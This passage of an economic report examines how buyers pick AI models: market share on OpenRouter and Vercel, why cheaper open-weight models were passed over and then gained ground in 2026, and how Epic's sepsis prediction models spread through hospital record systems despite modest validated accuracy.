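Over a longer period, rivals matter much more. Zhang and colleagues followed leading versions through their first year and estimated that newer models from other developers accounted for about four fifths of the share those versions lost. The developer's own new versions accounted for between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily buyers switch between versions from one developer. The method assumes that a version's appeal stays constant after six months if its price doesn't change. With a cutoff anywhere from 12 to 45 weeks, rivals account for 76% to 90% of the loss, but with a cutoff of a year they account for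 only 53%.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Fradkin measured token counts, and a model's token count can hold steady while its market share falls sharply if the market is growing fast. Among the leading versions still on sale after a year, the typical one lost 91% of its token share but only 8% of its revenue, because the market's revenue had grown about twelvefold. Buyers also take time to switch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment to a new release takes five and a half weeks, so charts that end 20 days after a launch leave out much of it.

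Zhang and colleagues also studied 277 applications that use OpenRouter. A new leading model typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of arriving on the marketplace, and older models lost share within each application. But applications that relied on older models grew slightly faster than the rest. Quality therefore helped determine which developer supplied the model, although the applications that adopted new models fastest had no visible advantage over the others. The vendor of a claims tool, which is an application in this sense, may need to keep up with better models and still win or lose customers for other reasons.

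### Buyers who settle on one model

On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. In June 2025, however, most of these firms still put over 90% of their use on a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most were experimenting rather than choosing the best model for each task. Azure offered few popular models from other developers, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how firms divide their work between, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic.

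Fradkin saw more mixing of models on OpenRouter, where users of the coding apps Cline and Roo Code chose Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models in large numbers. But each app's total combines many users, each of whom could favour a single model. By 2026, heavy users seem to spread their work across more models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. In July, three in four of the larger teams on the gateway moved at least a tenth of their use from one model to another.

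Some users stay with old models even when replacing them is easy. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined requests to hosted open-weight models and found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 still received more requests than the newer V3.2. Similar behaviour on OpenRouter surprised economists at a workshop run by MIT FutureTech, a research group. The group's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that testing a replacement may be expensive, or that users have built their applications around one model. Zhang and colleagues point out that a buyer with a lot of traffic can recover such costs within weeks, while a small buyer may never recover them.

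### From benchmark scores to market share

In spring 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark, compared with 60.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. Gemini cost $1.25 per million input tokens, and Claude cost $3. Yet people used Claude more on OpenRouter, partly because Google at first limited use of the new Gemini, whose share rose later. Fradkin also asks whether Claude was better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, or whether it benefited from its brand and a closer fit with coding tools.

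Benchmarks miss some things that buyers care about, so a lower-scoring model may be the better one for a buyer's job. A model with a high average score may occasionally fail badly, or write in a style that programmers find tiresome to read. Speed differs even when the weights are identical. About 14% of the daily figures that Demirer and colleagues collected from providers of open-weight models showed an output speed more than five times that of the slowest provider of the same model. Two models with the same score and listed price can also differ in how much they cost per task. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had about a seventh of the share of other models with the same capability, listed price and speed. They attribute this to the extra tokens that reasoning models use on each task.

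An unexplained success could reflect hidden quality, but brand or integration could produce the same result. If every such success were credited to quality, no sales figure could count against the quality position. Zhang and colleagues allowed for quarterly changes in each developer's general popularity, which should absorb much of the effect of its brand, and the estimated effect of capability changed by only 5%. Buyers therefore do respond to capability itself, even if it doesn't explain every model's share.

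A more direct test came when export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks in June 2026. In July, its daily use on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new to the model. Those teams can't have chosen it out of habit, although they might have chosen it because of Anthropic's reputation. Many of the earlier teams may have found a substitute good enough to keep.

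An insurer can test whether it prefers a model for its quality by running a few thousand past claims through two models inside the same tool, without telling staff which is which. If it then buys the model that made more errors, took longer and cost more, something other than quality explains the choice.

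## Why cheaper open models were passed over, and what changed in 2026

Many buyers on OpenRouter seem to have made similar choices in 2025. They paid for closed models although cheaper open-weight models scored higher on standard tests. By July 2026 most tokens went to models from outside the leading US laboratories, but most of the money still seems to have gone to closed models.

### The discount that buyers declined

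Nagle and Yue collected daily usage and price data from May to September 2025 and matched them with benchmark scores. Open-weight models handled 21% of tokens on average and earned 4% of revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models took in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while those of DeepSeek, the open developer with the most revenue, took in $76,000.

Over the whole period, closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones. The gap was wider in the summer, when closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and open ones cost $0.23. Nagle and Yue attribute the gap mainly to competition between inference providers. Sixteen providers sold DeepSeek V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5.

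The difference in performance was much smaller. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, open models averaged 90% of the closed models' scores, weighted by usage. In the first half of 2024, open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score. A year later, they took 13.

To see whether price and scores could explain who used what, Nagle and Yue fitted this equation to data for July 2025:

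log(tokens) = *β*₁ log(price) + *β*₂ (benchmark scores) + *β*₃ (open) + error

The coefficient *β*₃ measures the difference in use between open and closed models with the same price and scores. The estimates ran from about −1.0 to −2.1. Since the equation is in logarithms, this means an open model received 12% to 37% as many tokens as a comparable closed one (*e*^(−2.1) to *e*^(−1.0)). Some versions allowed benchmark scores to matter more for one kind of model than for the other, and their estimates were too imprecise to rule out no difference. The coefficient also includes the effects of everything else that set open models apart, such as less familiar brands.

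Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B, for example, scored 0.75 on GPQA, compared with 0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and also did better on a coding benchmark. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more.

### How the $24.8 billion estimate is built

Nagle and Yue then asked how much buyers could have saved. For each closed model and each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less. When they found one, they calculated the effect of moving all of the closed model's tokens to it. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among candidates: the highest score, the lowest price or the best ratio of the two. In the median case, spending would have fallen by 70.6%. Average benchmark performance would have risen by about 14%.

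OpenRouter's customers spent $49 million in those 14 weeks, so scaling up to the whole market took a second estimate. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, had surveyed technology leaders at 150 companies and put spending on models at $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue assumed that spending would keep growing exponentially, which brought the full year to $35.1 billion. The saving is then

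$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion

Two other methods of estimating the market's size gave higher figures, up to $48.3 billion. But the preferred figure depends heavily on how much spending is assumed to have grown. If spending in the second half of the year had equalled the first half's, the market would have been $17.2 billion and the saving about $12 billion. The calculation also treats OpenRouter's customers as typical. Nagle and Yue think these customers were more willing than most to try open models, in which case buyers elsewhere passed up even more savings.

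Nagle acknowledges in an interview with Eastwood (*AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*) that the saving does not include the cost of switching. Not all of the saving depends on open weights, because some buyers could have moved to a newer, cheaper closed model.

Nagle and Yue also estimated the reverse case, in which open models disappeared and their users switched to closed models that scored at least as well. Those users would have paid only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more a year, partly because there were few of them.

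### When a matching score is not a substitute

The simulation treats an open model as a replacement for a closed one if it scores higher on a benchmark. Much of the usage it moved to open models came from models popular with programmers, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok Code Fast 1. A good score on science questions doesn't show that a model can change a dozen files without breaking a program. One of the four benchmarks did test coding, but with self-contained problems from programming contests.

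Nagle and Yue list several possible reasons why buyers passed over cheaper open models, including qualities that benchmarks miss, switching costs, the wish for a supplier that can be held legally responsible, and lack of information. Some buyers may not have noticed the newer models, and Nagle has met companies that wrongly believed an open model would make their private data public. The data can't separate these explanations, which matters because better information would help a buyer who is mistaken about privacy but not one who has tested the open model and found it worse.

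The discount can also shrink if the cheaper model uses more tokens for the same job. Kimi K3's listed prices were roughly half those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Taboga points out that running the same tests on Kimi K3 cost only 29% less, and that it produced about twice as many output tokens as the median model. Nagle and Yue assumed in their simulation that the replacement model would use as many tokens as the original.

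A company could pass over a cheaper open model for an AI decision tool without being ignorant or stuck in its habits, because the saving may be too small to matter. Suppose the larger insurer, with 1 million claims a year, uses 10,000 tokens on each. At the average prices of summer 2025, a closed model would cost it $18,600 a year and an open one $2,300. The $16,300 difference would cover about 5,400 errors at $3 each, or roughly half a percentage point of accuracy. If the open model is a full point less accurate, the closed one costs less overall once errors are counted, even at eight times the price. If the two are equally accurate, the insurer would need just over three years to recover a $50,000 bill for testing the new model.

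But a company such as Lindy, whose product uses tokens all day, could save enough with a cheaper model to pay for a great deal of testing.

### The reversal on OpenRouter

In one week of January 2026, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens, by Taboga's estimate. In a week of July they handled 23%.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four laboratories | Everything else |
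|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2026 | 7.5 trillion tokens | 4.6 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.0 trillion tokens | 13.2 trillion | 44.8 trillion |

The four laboratories' traffic nearly tripled, but their share fell because use of all other models, mostly open-weight but including some closed ones, grew almost sixteenfold. The four laboratories' closed models accounted for 17% of the 50.5 trillion weekly tokens that OpenRouter gained in those six months.

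DeepSeek also overtook Google in the number of requests on OpenRouter on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks, according to Mozilla. A few customers with very long documents could distort a count of tokens, but they would have less effect on a count of requests.

The shift continued into the autumn. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Six of that week's top nine models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models handled 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In early December, only two of the top ten models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* came from the four US laboratories, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Together they handled 17 trillion of the top ten's 147 trillion weekly tokens.

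More than half of those 147 trillion tokens went to a single DeepSeek model, whose use had just fallen by 28% in a week. That drop was about 30 trillion tokens, far more than the two US models handled together. Because use can swing this much, a model's share of tokens in any one week is a poor measure of how many customers prefer it.

OpenRouter also misses most of the market for open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" and looks instead at companies that specialise in running open models. One of them, Fireworks, announced that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers had customised. At that rate, this part of Fireworks's business handles more tokens in a week than all of OpenRouter.

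### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Vercel publishes shares of both tokens and spending for its gateway, so the two can be compared. Open-weight models had 11% of tokens in April 2026. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives the June figures, and Vercel published the July figures a month later. The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

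| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average closed price as a multiple of the open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Under 4% | About 10 or more |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% | About 6 |
| August | 56% | 14% | About 8 |

The last column follows from the other two. If open models handle a share *m* of tokens and receive a share *r* of spending, the average closed token costs

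[(1 − *r*) / (1 − *m*)] ÷ (*r* / *m*)

times as much as the average open one. By October the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

Spending shares can understate the effect of open models. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models can limit what the laboratories charge without taking their customers. If Google cut a price to keep an insurer, the insurer would still count as a closed-model customer but would pay less. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the average price of a token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2% in August. Some of that fall reflects the shift to cheaper models, so we can't tell from it how much the laboratories cut their prices.

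Lower prices also affect OpenRouter, because it charges a percentage fee. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that cheaper tokens cut OpenRouter's earnings per token by about 60%. Its total revenue still grew quickly because customers used so many more tokens.

### How far open models trail

On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, were closed, and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much per token. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average.

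Mozilla reached a similar figure, 4.4 months, with data from the evaluator METR. METR measures models by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that they complete half the time. If that length doubles every *D* months for closed models, and open models are *L* months behind, then closed models can handle tasks that are

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as long. Mozilla estimates *D* at 5.5 months, which gives 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74. When the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open model can manage tasks of about seven hours. Buyers whose tasks take three hours have little reason to pay for the difference, and those whose tasks take ten hours have a strong one.

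The lag varies a lot between kinds of work. Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of web-interface coding when it was released, and it nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol at operating a computer through typed commands. Closed models kept a clear lead in professional knowledge work, where Claude Fable 5 was 92 points ahead of K3 on a scale borrowed from chess ratings. A gap of that size means graders would prefer Fable 5's work in about 63% of direct comparisons. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. An insurer that has to find three contradictory statements in a long injury file should give that result more weight than the overall index. But many of the scores come from the developers' own tests, so the insurer would still want to try the models on its own files.

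### From trial to production

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% of them used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models ran them in production, meaning in a working product, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

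Each rate covers only developers who use that kind of model. Multiplying each by the share of developers in that group gives about 40% of all developers with an open model in production and about 45% with a closed one. The 12-point gap among users is therefore about five points among all developers.

The gap is mainly in large companies. At businesses with 2 to 50 employees, the production rates were nearly equal, at 54% for closed models and 53% for open ones. At companies with more than 1,000 employees, they were 73% and 57%. SlashData reasons that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would do better with open models too, so it attributes the gap to immature tools for hosting, updating and connecting them. Another possibility is that large companies have the staff to run open models but also have stricter legal and security reviews, and these effects could cancel out.

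Only 17% of respondents named poor model performance as a challenge, fewer than named computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) or complex deployment (23%). Developers who had stopped using open models reported operational problems more often than those who still used them, but the two groups mentioned cost about equally often.

The survey does not establish that quality hardly matters. A developer who uses both kinds of model can send the hard tasks to the closed one and never find the open one lacking. The survey also gives a hobbyist's answer the same weight as one from a bank's lead engineer. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and that campaign benefits from a finding that the models are good enough and the tools need work.

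### Large companies are harder to see

Surveys of corporate technology chiefs, such as the one by a16z, have shown closed suppliers well ahead. They include direct contracts, which are missing from gateway data, but the firms that publish them aren't neutral. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, so each gains if investors believe that companies will keep paying for closed models. Both have also invested in OpenRouter, which benefits when customers use many suppliers.

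Usage records show a similar pattern for the first half of 2026. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway ran an open-weight model in production in June. Open models already handled 29% of all tokens there. The two figures cover different groups, since the gateway also serves individuals and small firms, but they suggest that a minority of heavy users accounted for much of the early growth. By late August the open models' share had risen to 62%, but there is no matching count of the enterprise customers using them.

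### Why buyers moved when they did

Open models were already cheap in 2025, so a low price can't by itself explain a change in 2026. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, found that the median price of closed models was 5.6 times that of open ones, with no measurable change in the gap since 2023. However, the estimate of that change is compatible with anything from a gap narrowing by 23% a year to one widening by 86% a year, and the analysis gives unused models the same weight as popular ones. DeepSeek provides better evidence. It raised its list prices on 16 August, more than doubling its output price, and the share of open models on Vercel's gateway kept rising in the following weeks.

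Tighter budgets would make the long-standing discount on open models more attractive. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, so a company's bill can grow even as the price per token falls. But the biggest corporate spenders in Ramp's data did not cut back until August, after open models had nearly tripled their share on Vercel's gateway between April and June. Budget pressure may have sped up the shift to open models, but those cuts came too late to have started it.

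The quality gap doesn't explain the change either. Open models were 13 weeks behind on GPQA in early 2025 and about four months behind on broader measures in mid-2026. The measures differ, so the lag may not have grown, but nothing suggests that it shrank just before buyers changed their minds.

Even if open models stay equally far behind closed ones, the market can shift suddenly when buyers need a fixed level of quality. Suppose an insurer needs 93% accuracy, and the best closed model reaches it in January. The insurer has to buy that model or wait. In May an open model reaches 93% at a fifth of the price. The best closed model may still be two points ahead, but the insurer doesn't need the extra accuracy, so it switches. The same happens in other tasks with a fixed requirement, and many of these requirements may be similar, so many buyers could switch at about the same time. Where buyers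 always benefit from higher quality, the closed model keeps its customers for as long as it stays ahead.

This explanation fits several details of 2026. DeepSeek went from less than 1% of Vercel's tokens in April to 22.6% in June, much faster than one would expect if buyers had been slowly overcoming their habits. Lambert describes the release of another open model, GLM 5.2, as a step change for open agents. In July, the shift from Google to DeepSeek happened mostly in consumer products, where DeepSeek more than tripled its share of the tokens used by personal assistants in a single month. Anthropic still took most of the spending on coding agents. If buyers had been mistaken about open models in general, they should have switched to them for coding as well.

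The threshold explanation also casts doubt on part of the $24.8 billion. Some buyers who passed over open models in 2025 may have been right that the models weren't yet good enough for their work, whatever the benchmarks showed. Others probably did overpay, since many closed models that Nagle and Yue marked as beaten were old, and a newer model from the same developer would have been better and cheaper. This kind of inattention seems rarer now, at least on gateways. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models in Vercel's data have a half-life of six weeks.

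Better tools may matter for companies that run open models themselves, which the survey's respondents had trouble doing. These tools explain less of the shift on OpenRouter and Vercel, where customers don't host the models themselves and could choose an open one as easily in 2025 as in 2026. For those customers, the harness may have improved, if agent makers began testing their software as carefully with open models as with Claude.

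New customers could account for much of the reversal even if no existing customer switched. OpenRouter's traffic grew almost eightfold between January and July 2026. If every existing customer had kept its closed model and the newcomers had brought mostly simple, high-volume work, the four laboratories' share would still have collapsed while their use kept rising, as it did. Some companies did move existing work, as Lindy did, but one startup's example can't show how common that was. Separating the effect of new customers from that of switching would require records of what the same customers spent on open and closed models for the same task over those six months.

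## Hospital prediction tools: adoption through the record system

A programmer can switch models on OpenRouter in a minute, but a hospital needs much longer to replace its sepsis alarm because the alarm works through the electronic health record, the software where staff keep each patient's test results, notes and prescriptions. Epic is the largest supplier of these records in the United States, with 43.7% of the acute-care market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). It also supplies prediction tools that run inside the record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted its sepsis model with little independent evidence that it worked, and many kept it after the evidence proved unfavorable.

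### From patient record to treatment

Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a fast pulse. A nurse enters his vital signs in the record, and the laboratory adds his blood results later. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model combines 66 inputs, such as age, diagnoses and medication, into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates the score every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

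An alert appears on a clinician's screen once the score passes a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a first trial, but each hospital group sets its own (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). A nurse or doctor then examines the man and may order blood cultures and antibiotics. If staff think the alert is false, many hospitals let them mute further alerts for a few hours.

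The company that owns the record system starts with an advantage at every step.

| Step | What the record vendor already has | What an outside vendor must build or ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the inputs | Vital signs, test results and prescriptions in its own database | A live feed from each hospital, matched to that hospital's names for each test |
| Calculate the score | Software that already processes the record | Its own computers, or permission to use the hospital's |
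| Show the alert | The screen that staff have open | A place on that screen, or a separate app that staff must check |
| Start treatment | Order forms close to the alert | A link to those forms |
| Learn from the result | A record of what happened to the patient | The same outcomes, sent back to it |

An outside vendor may have a legal right to some of this data, but it still has to do the technical work at each hospital. Ambience, a startup that sells note-taking software, succeeded in building its tools into Epic's own applications, Hyperspace and Haiku. Clinicians can start a recording and get a summary without leaving Epic, according to *Onvida Health and Ambience Healthcare Launch Ambient AI Integration with Epic* (Pennic, 2025).

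Hospitals also have work to do when the model comes from their record vendor. When Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, prepared version 2 for a trial, Epic supplied the model's design and the list of inputs. The group's own staff matched those inputs to local data and trained the model on about 250,000 past hospital stays and emergency visits (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). A small hospital may have nobody who can do this.

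### How version 1 spread

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It was a regression formula with the same fixed weights at every hospital, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays.

Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1.

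For every 1,000 hospital stays in the Michigan study, about 66 patients developed sepsis. The model flagged 181 patients, but only 22 of them had sepsis, so it missed the other 44 cases, or 67%. Flagging 181 patients at random would have caught 12 cases. Doctors gave all but about five of the 22 patients antibiotics in time anyway, so staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped.

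Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic disputed the findings, saying the researchers had set the alert threshold too low, which produces more false alarms. But a higher threshold would have missed more cases. A separate study of 11,500 patients had linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. That result is a reason not to dismiss the tool, although a hospital that installs an alarm may also train its staff to look for sepsis, and the training could save lives however accurate the alarm is.

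Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors (University of Michigan IHPI, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the score could rise too late for a warning to help. In a later evaluation of 77,000 patients, the model looked accurate if researchers counted the predictions it made after tests or treatment for sepsis had begun (Michigan Engineering, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

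Hospitals that adopted version 1 before 2021 had little to go on besides Epic's own figures, so they did not knowingly choose convenience over accuracy. Their choice shows that a tool can spread through the record system before buyers know how good it is. Their decisions after they had better information are stronger evidence of their preferences.

### What version 2 means for a ward

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a large collection of decision trees instead of a fixed formula, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients, and it scored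 higher than version 1 at every site.

To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score. The table converts their rates into numbers of patients.

| Health system | AUROC | Sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters | Patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 41 | about 190 | 25 | 16 |
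| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 64 | about 150 | 38 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 35 | about 80 | 21 | 14 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 18 | about 50 | 11 | 7 |

Depending on the site, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. This share is called the positive predictive value, and it can be low even when the AUROC is high, because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth, the model wrongly flagged only 4% of the patients without sepsis. But these patients accounted for 982 of every 1,000 encounters, so there were about 39 false alarms and 11 correct ones per 1,000 encounters.

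The table leaves out people who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the laboratory had produced a blood count. Version 2 can't score these patients reliably. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model flagged only about 42% of all cases there in advance.

A nurse's workload also depends on how often the alarm goes off for the same patient. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff who responded to every score above the threshold would check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues found a similar problem at Tufts Medicine, where the untuned model ran without showing its scores to staff. When they counted every prediction instead of counting each patient once, the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. When they simulated muting the alarm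 for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later ones that mattered.

Still, version 2's correct alerts came early enough to be useful. At the four health systems in the larger study, the typical correct alert came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis and 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors ordered the tests or drugs that suggest they suspected it. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients were more likely to survive.

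### Hospitals that stayed with version 1

Organisations were slow to replace version 1 with version 2, although version 2 was better and came from the same vendor. This suggests that buyers needed more than a better model that fitted their records. In May 2025, two and a half years after version 2's release, 78 organisations used it and 125 still used version 1, by Epic's count. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

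Both versions run inside Epic's record, so integration can't explain this delay. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the only change to the workflow was which model triggered the alerts. The work of mapping data, training the model and checking the results is a more likely obstacle. A hospital can't simply copy another's settings, because the score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Some hospitals may also have stopped paying attention to the alarm and so see little reason to improve it.

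Hospitals could also have looked outside Epic. Wong and colleagues note that the developers of three other sepsis models, COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Sepsis Watch, have generally reported higher accuracy than version 2 achieved. But these results come from different hospitals, and the definition of sepsis alone can change an AUROC considerably. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same scores at Mass General Brigham and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. If a rival model's AUROC is only a few hundredths higher, the difference might disappear when both models are run on the same patients.

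Epic's other prediction tools have also had modest results. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review by Northwell Health researchers, who pooled 22 outside validations covering 2.3 million patients. The average AUROCs were 0.62 for predicting missed appointments, 0.65 for sepsis, 0.70 for unplanned readmission, 0.76 for the need for end-of-life care and 0.79 for sudden deterioration. All were below the figures Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models and pointed to the better results for version 2. This is a fair defence of its current products, but the review covered studies up to August 2025, when more than 100 organisations were still using the first-generation sepsis model.

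### When integration improves care

A hospital that prefers a tool built into its record system may be making a sound medical choice. At Emory, half of the correct alerts came less than 1.9 hours before sepsis. If a more accurate model showed its alerts in a separate app, and a nurse opened the app every four hours, she would see an alert with a 1.9-hour lead before sepsis began only about 48% of the time. An alert inside the record could reach her immediately. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in deaths, so the less accurate model could save more patients.

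Integration can also do harm. An embedded alarm that is usually wrong interrupts staff more reliably than a separate app they can ignore, and they may learn to dismiss the alarm. To test whether integration does more good than harm, a hospital group could randomly assign wards to receive the same model's alerts either inside the record or in a separate app. The validations measure the accuracy of embedded models and the surveys of hospital purchases count who uses them, so neither provides that comparison.

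### What the surveys measure

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) is an analysis of a federally funded survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals using it in 2024, 80% had models from their record vendor, 52% had models from third parties, and 50% had built some themselves. These shares add up to more than 100% because many hospitals use more than one source.

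These figures favour record vendors, because the survey asked only about models that run inside the record or open from it. A hospital whose sepsis alarm ran in a separate app would not have been counted as using it. The response rate was 51%, and hospitals interested in technology may have been more willing to answer. The analysts weighted the replies to correct for differences in size, ownership and location.

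Of the hospitals using the leading record vendor, almost certainly Epic, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of those using other vendors. Part of this difference comes from the kind of hospital that buys Epic. Hospitals that belonged to a larger group used predictive AI more often than independent ones (86% compared with 37%), and large hospitals used it more often than small ones.

Group membership by itself could explain at most about 25 points of the 40-point gap. To calculate this limit, suppose the record vendor made no difference and all 1,197 of the leading vendor's hospitals in the survey belonged to a group. Their rate of use would be 86%. The other vendors' 883 hospitals would then include all 460 independent ones, and their combined rate would be about 60%. Size, money and staff could account for some of the remaining 15 points, and the record vendor's tools for the rest.

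Record vendors had a weaker position in administrative work. Among hospitals that relied only on third-party or home-made models, 73% used them to simplify billing, compared with 58% of hospitals that had record-vendor models. The pattern reversed for treatment recommendations, at 16% and 53% respectively. Chang and colleagues think there may be an active, competitive market for administrative tools. A billing tool can run after the patient has gone home, so it may need less space on a doctor's screen.

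### Why executives choose Epic first

Redesign Health's *The Epic Effect* (2026) surveyed 112 senior executives at health systems that already used Epic. Of these, 71% said their organisation chose Epic's products whenever possible, and the other 29% said they compared Epic and outside vendors equally. Nobody preferred outside vendors by default, and 80% expected to favour Epic more in the next three to five years.

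When executives explained why they had chosen Epic over alternatives, 48% said its product was good enough, 50% mentioned the difficulty of installing an outside product, and 47% mentioned cost. Nearly half said an outside vendor must promise a significantly higher return than Epic, 29% said somewhat higher, and only 18% held both to the same standard.

These answers fit the view that quality matters only up to a threshold. But 91% of the executives had complete or significant confidence that Epic's AI would match the best outside products, so many of them didn't think they were giving up quality, at least in the long run. Their confidence has some basis. Epic plans to add Curiosity, a prediction model it trained on patients' charts, to its record system in March 2027. In a Yale study of 3,000 emergency patients with abdominal pain, Curiosity predicted hospital admissions after a return visit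 better than a conventional model.

Redesign Health invests in and builds healthcare companies, and its report includes advice for founders and investors. The firm had no obvious reason to exaggerate its finding about loyalty to Epic, which is bad news for many startups. The result that is more encouraging for startups deserves more caution. Although 64% of respondents said they would probably consider buying from a startup with three or fewer customers, the question applied to cases where they were already considering a vendor other than Epic. For-profit systems also supplied 52% of the respondents, compared with 11% of the hospitals in the federal survey.

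Some hospitals are buying from fewer companies. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) describes Epic's AI as an alternative to adding another vendor. Michael Hasselberg, an executive at Nebraska Medicine, gave a different reason in Axios' *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* (2026). He said it had never been easier for hospitals with data specialists to build tools themselves, which would take business from outside vendors without giving it to Epic.

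### Outside vendors won the first round in note-taking

The record vendor is not always the first to supply a hospital with an AI tool. An AI scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note. It becomes a decision tool when it also suggests diagnoses, tests or prescriptions for the doctor to approve.

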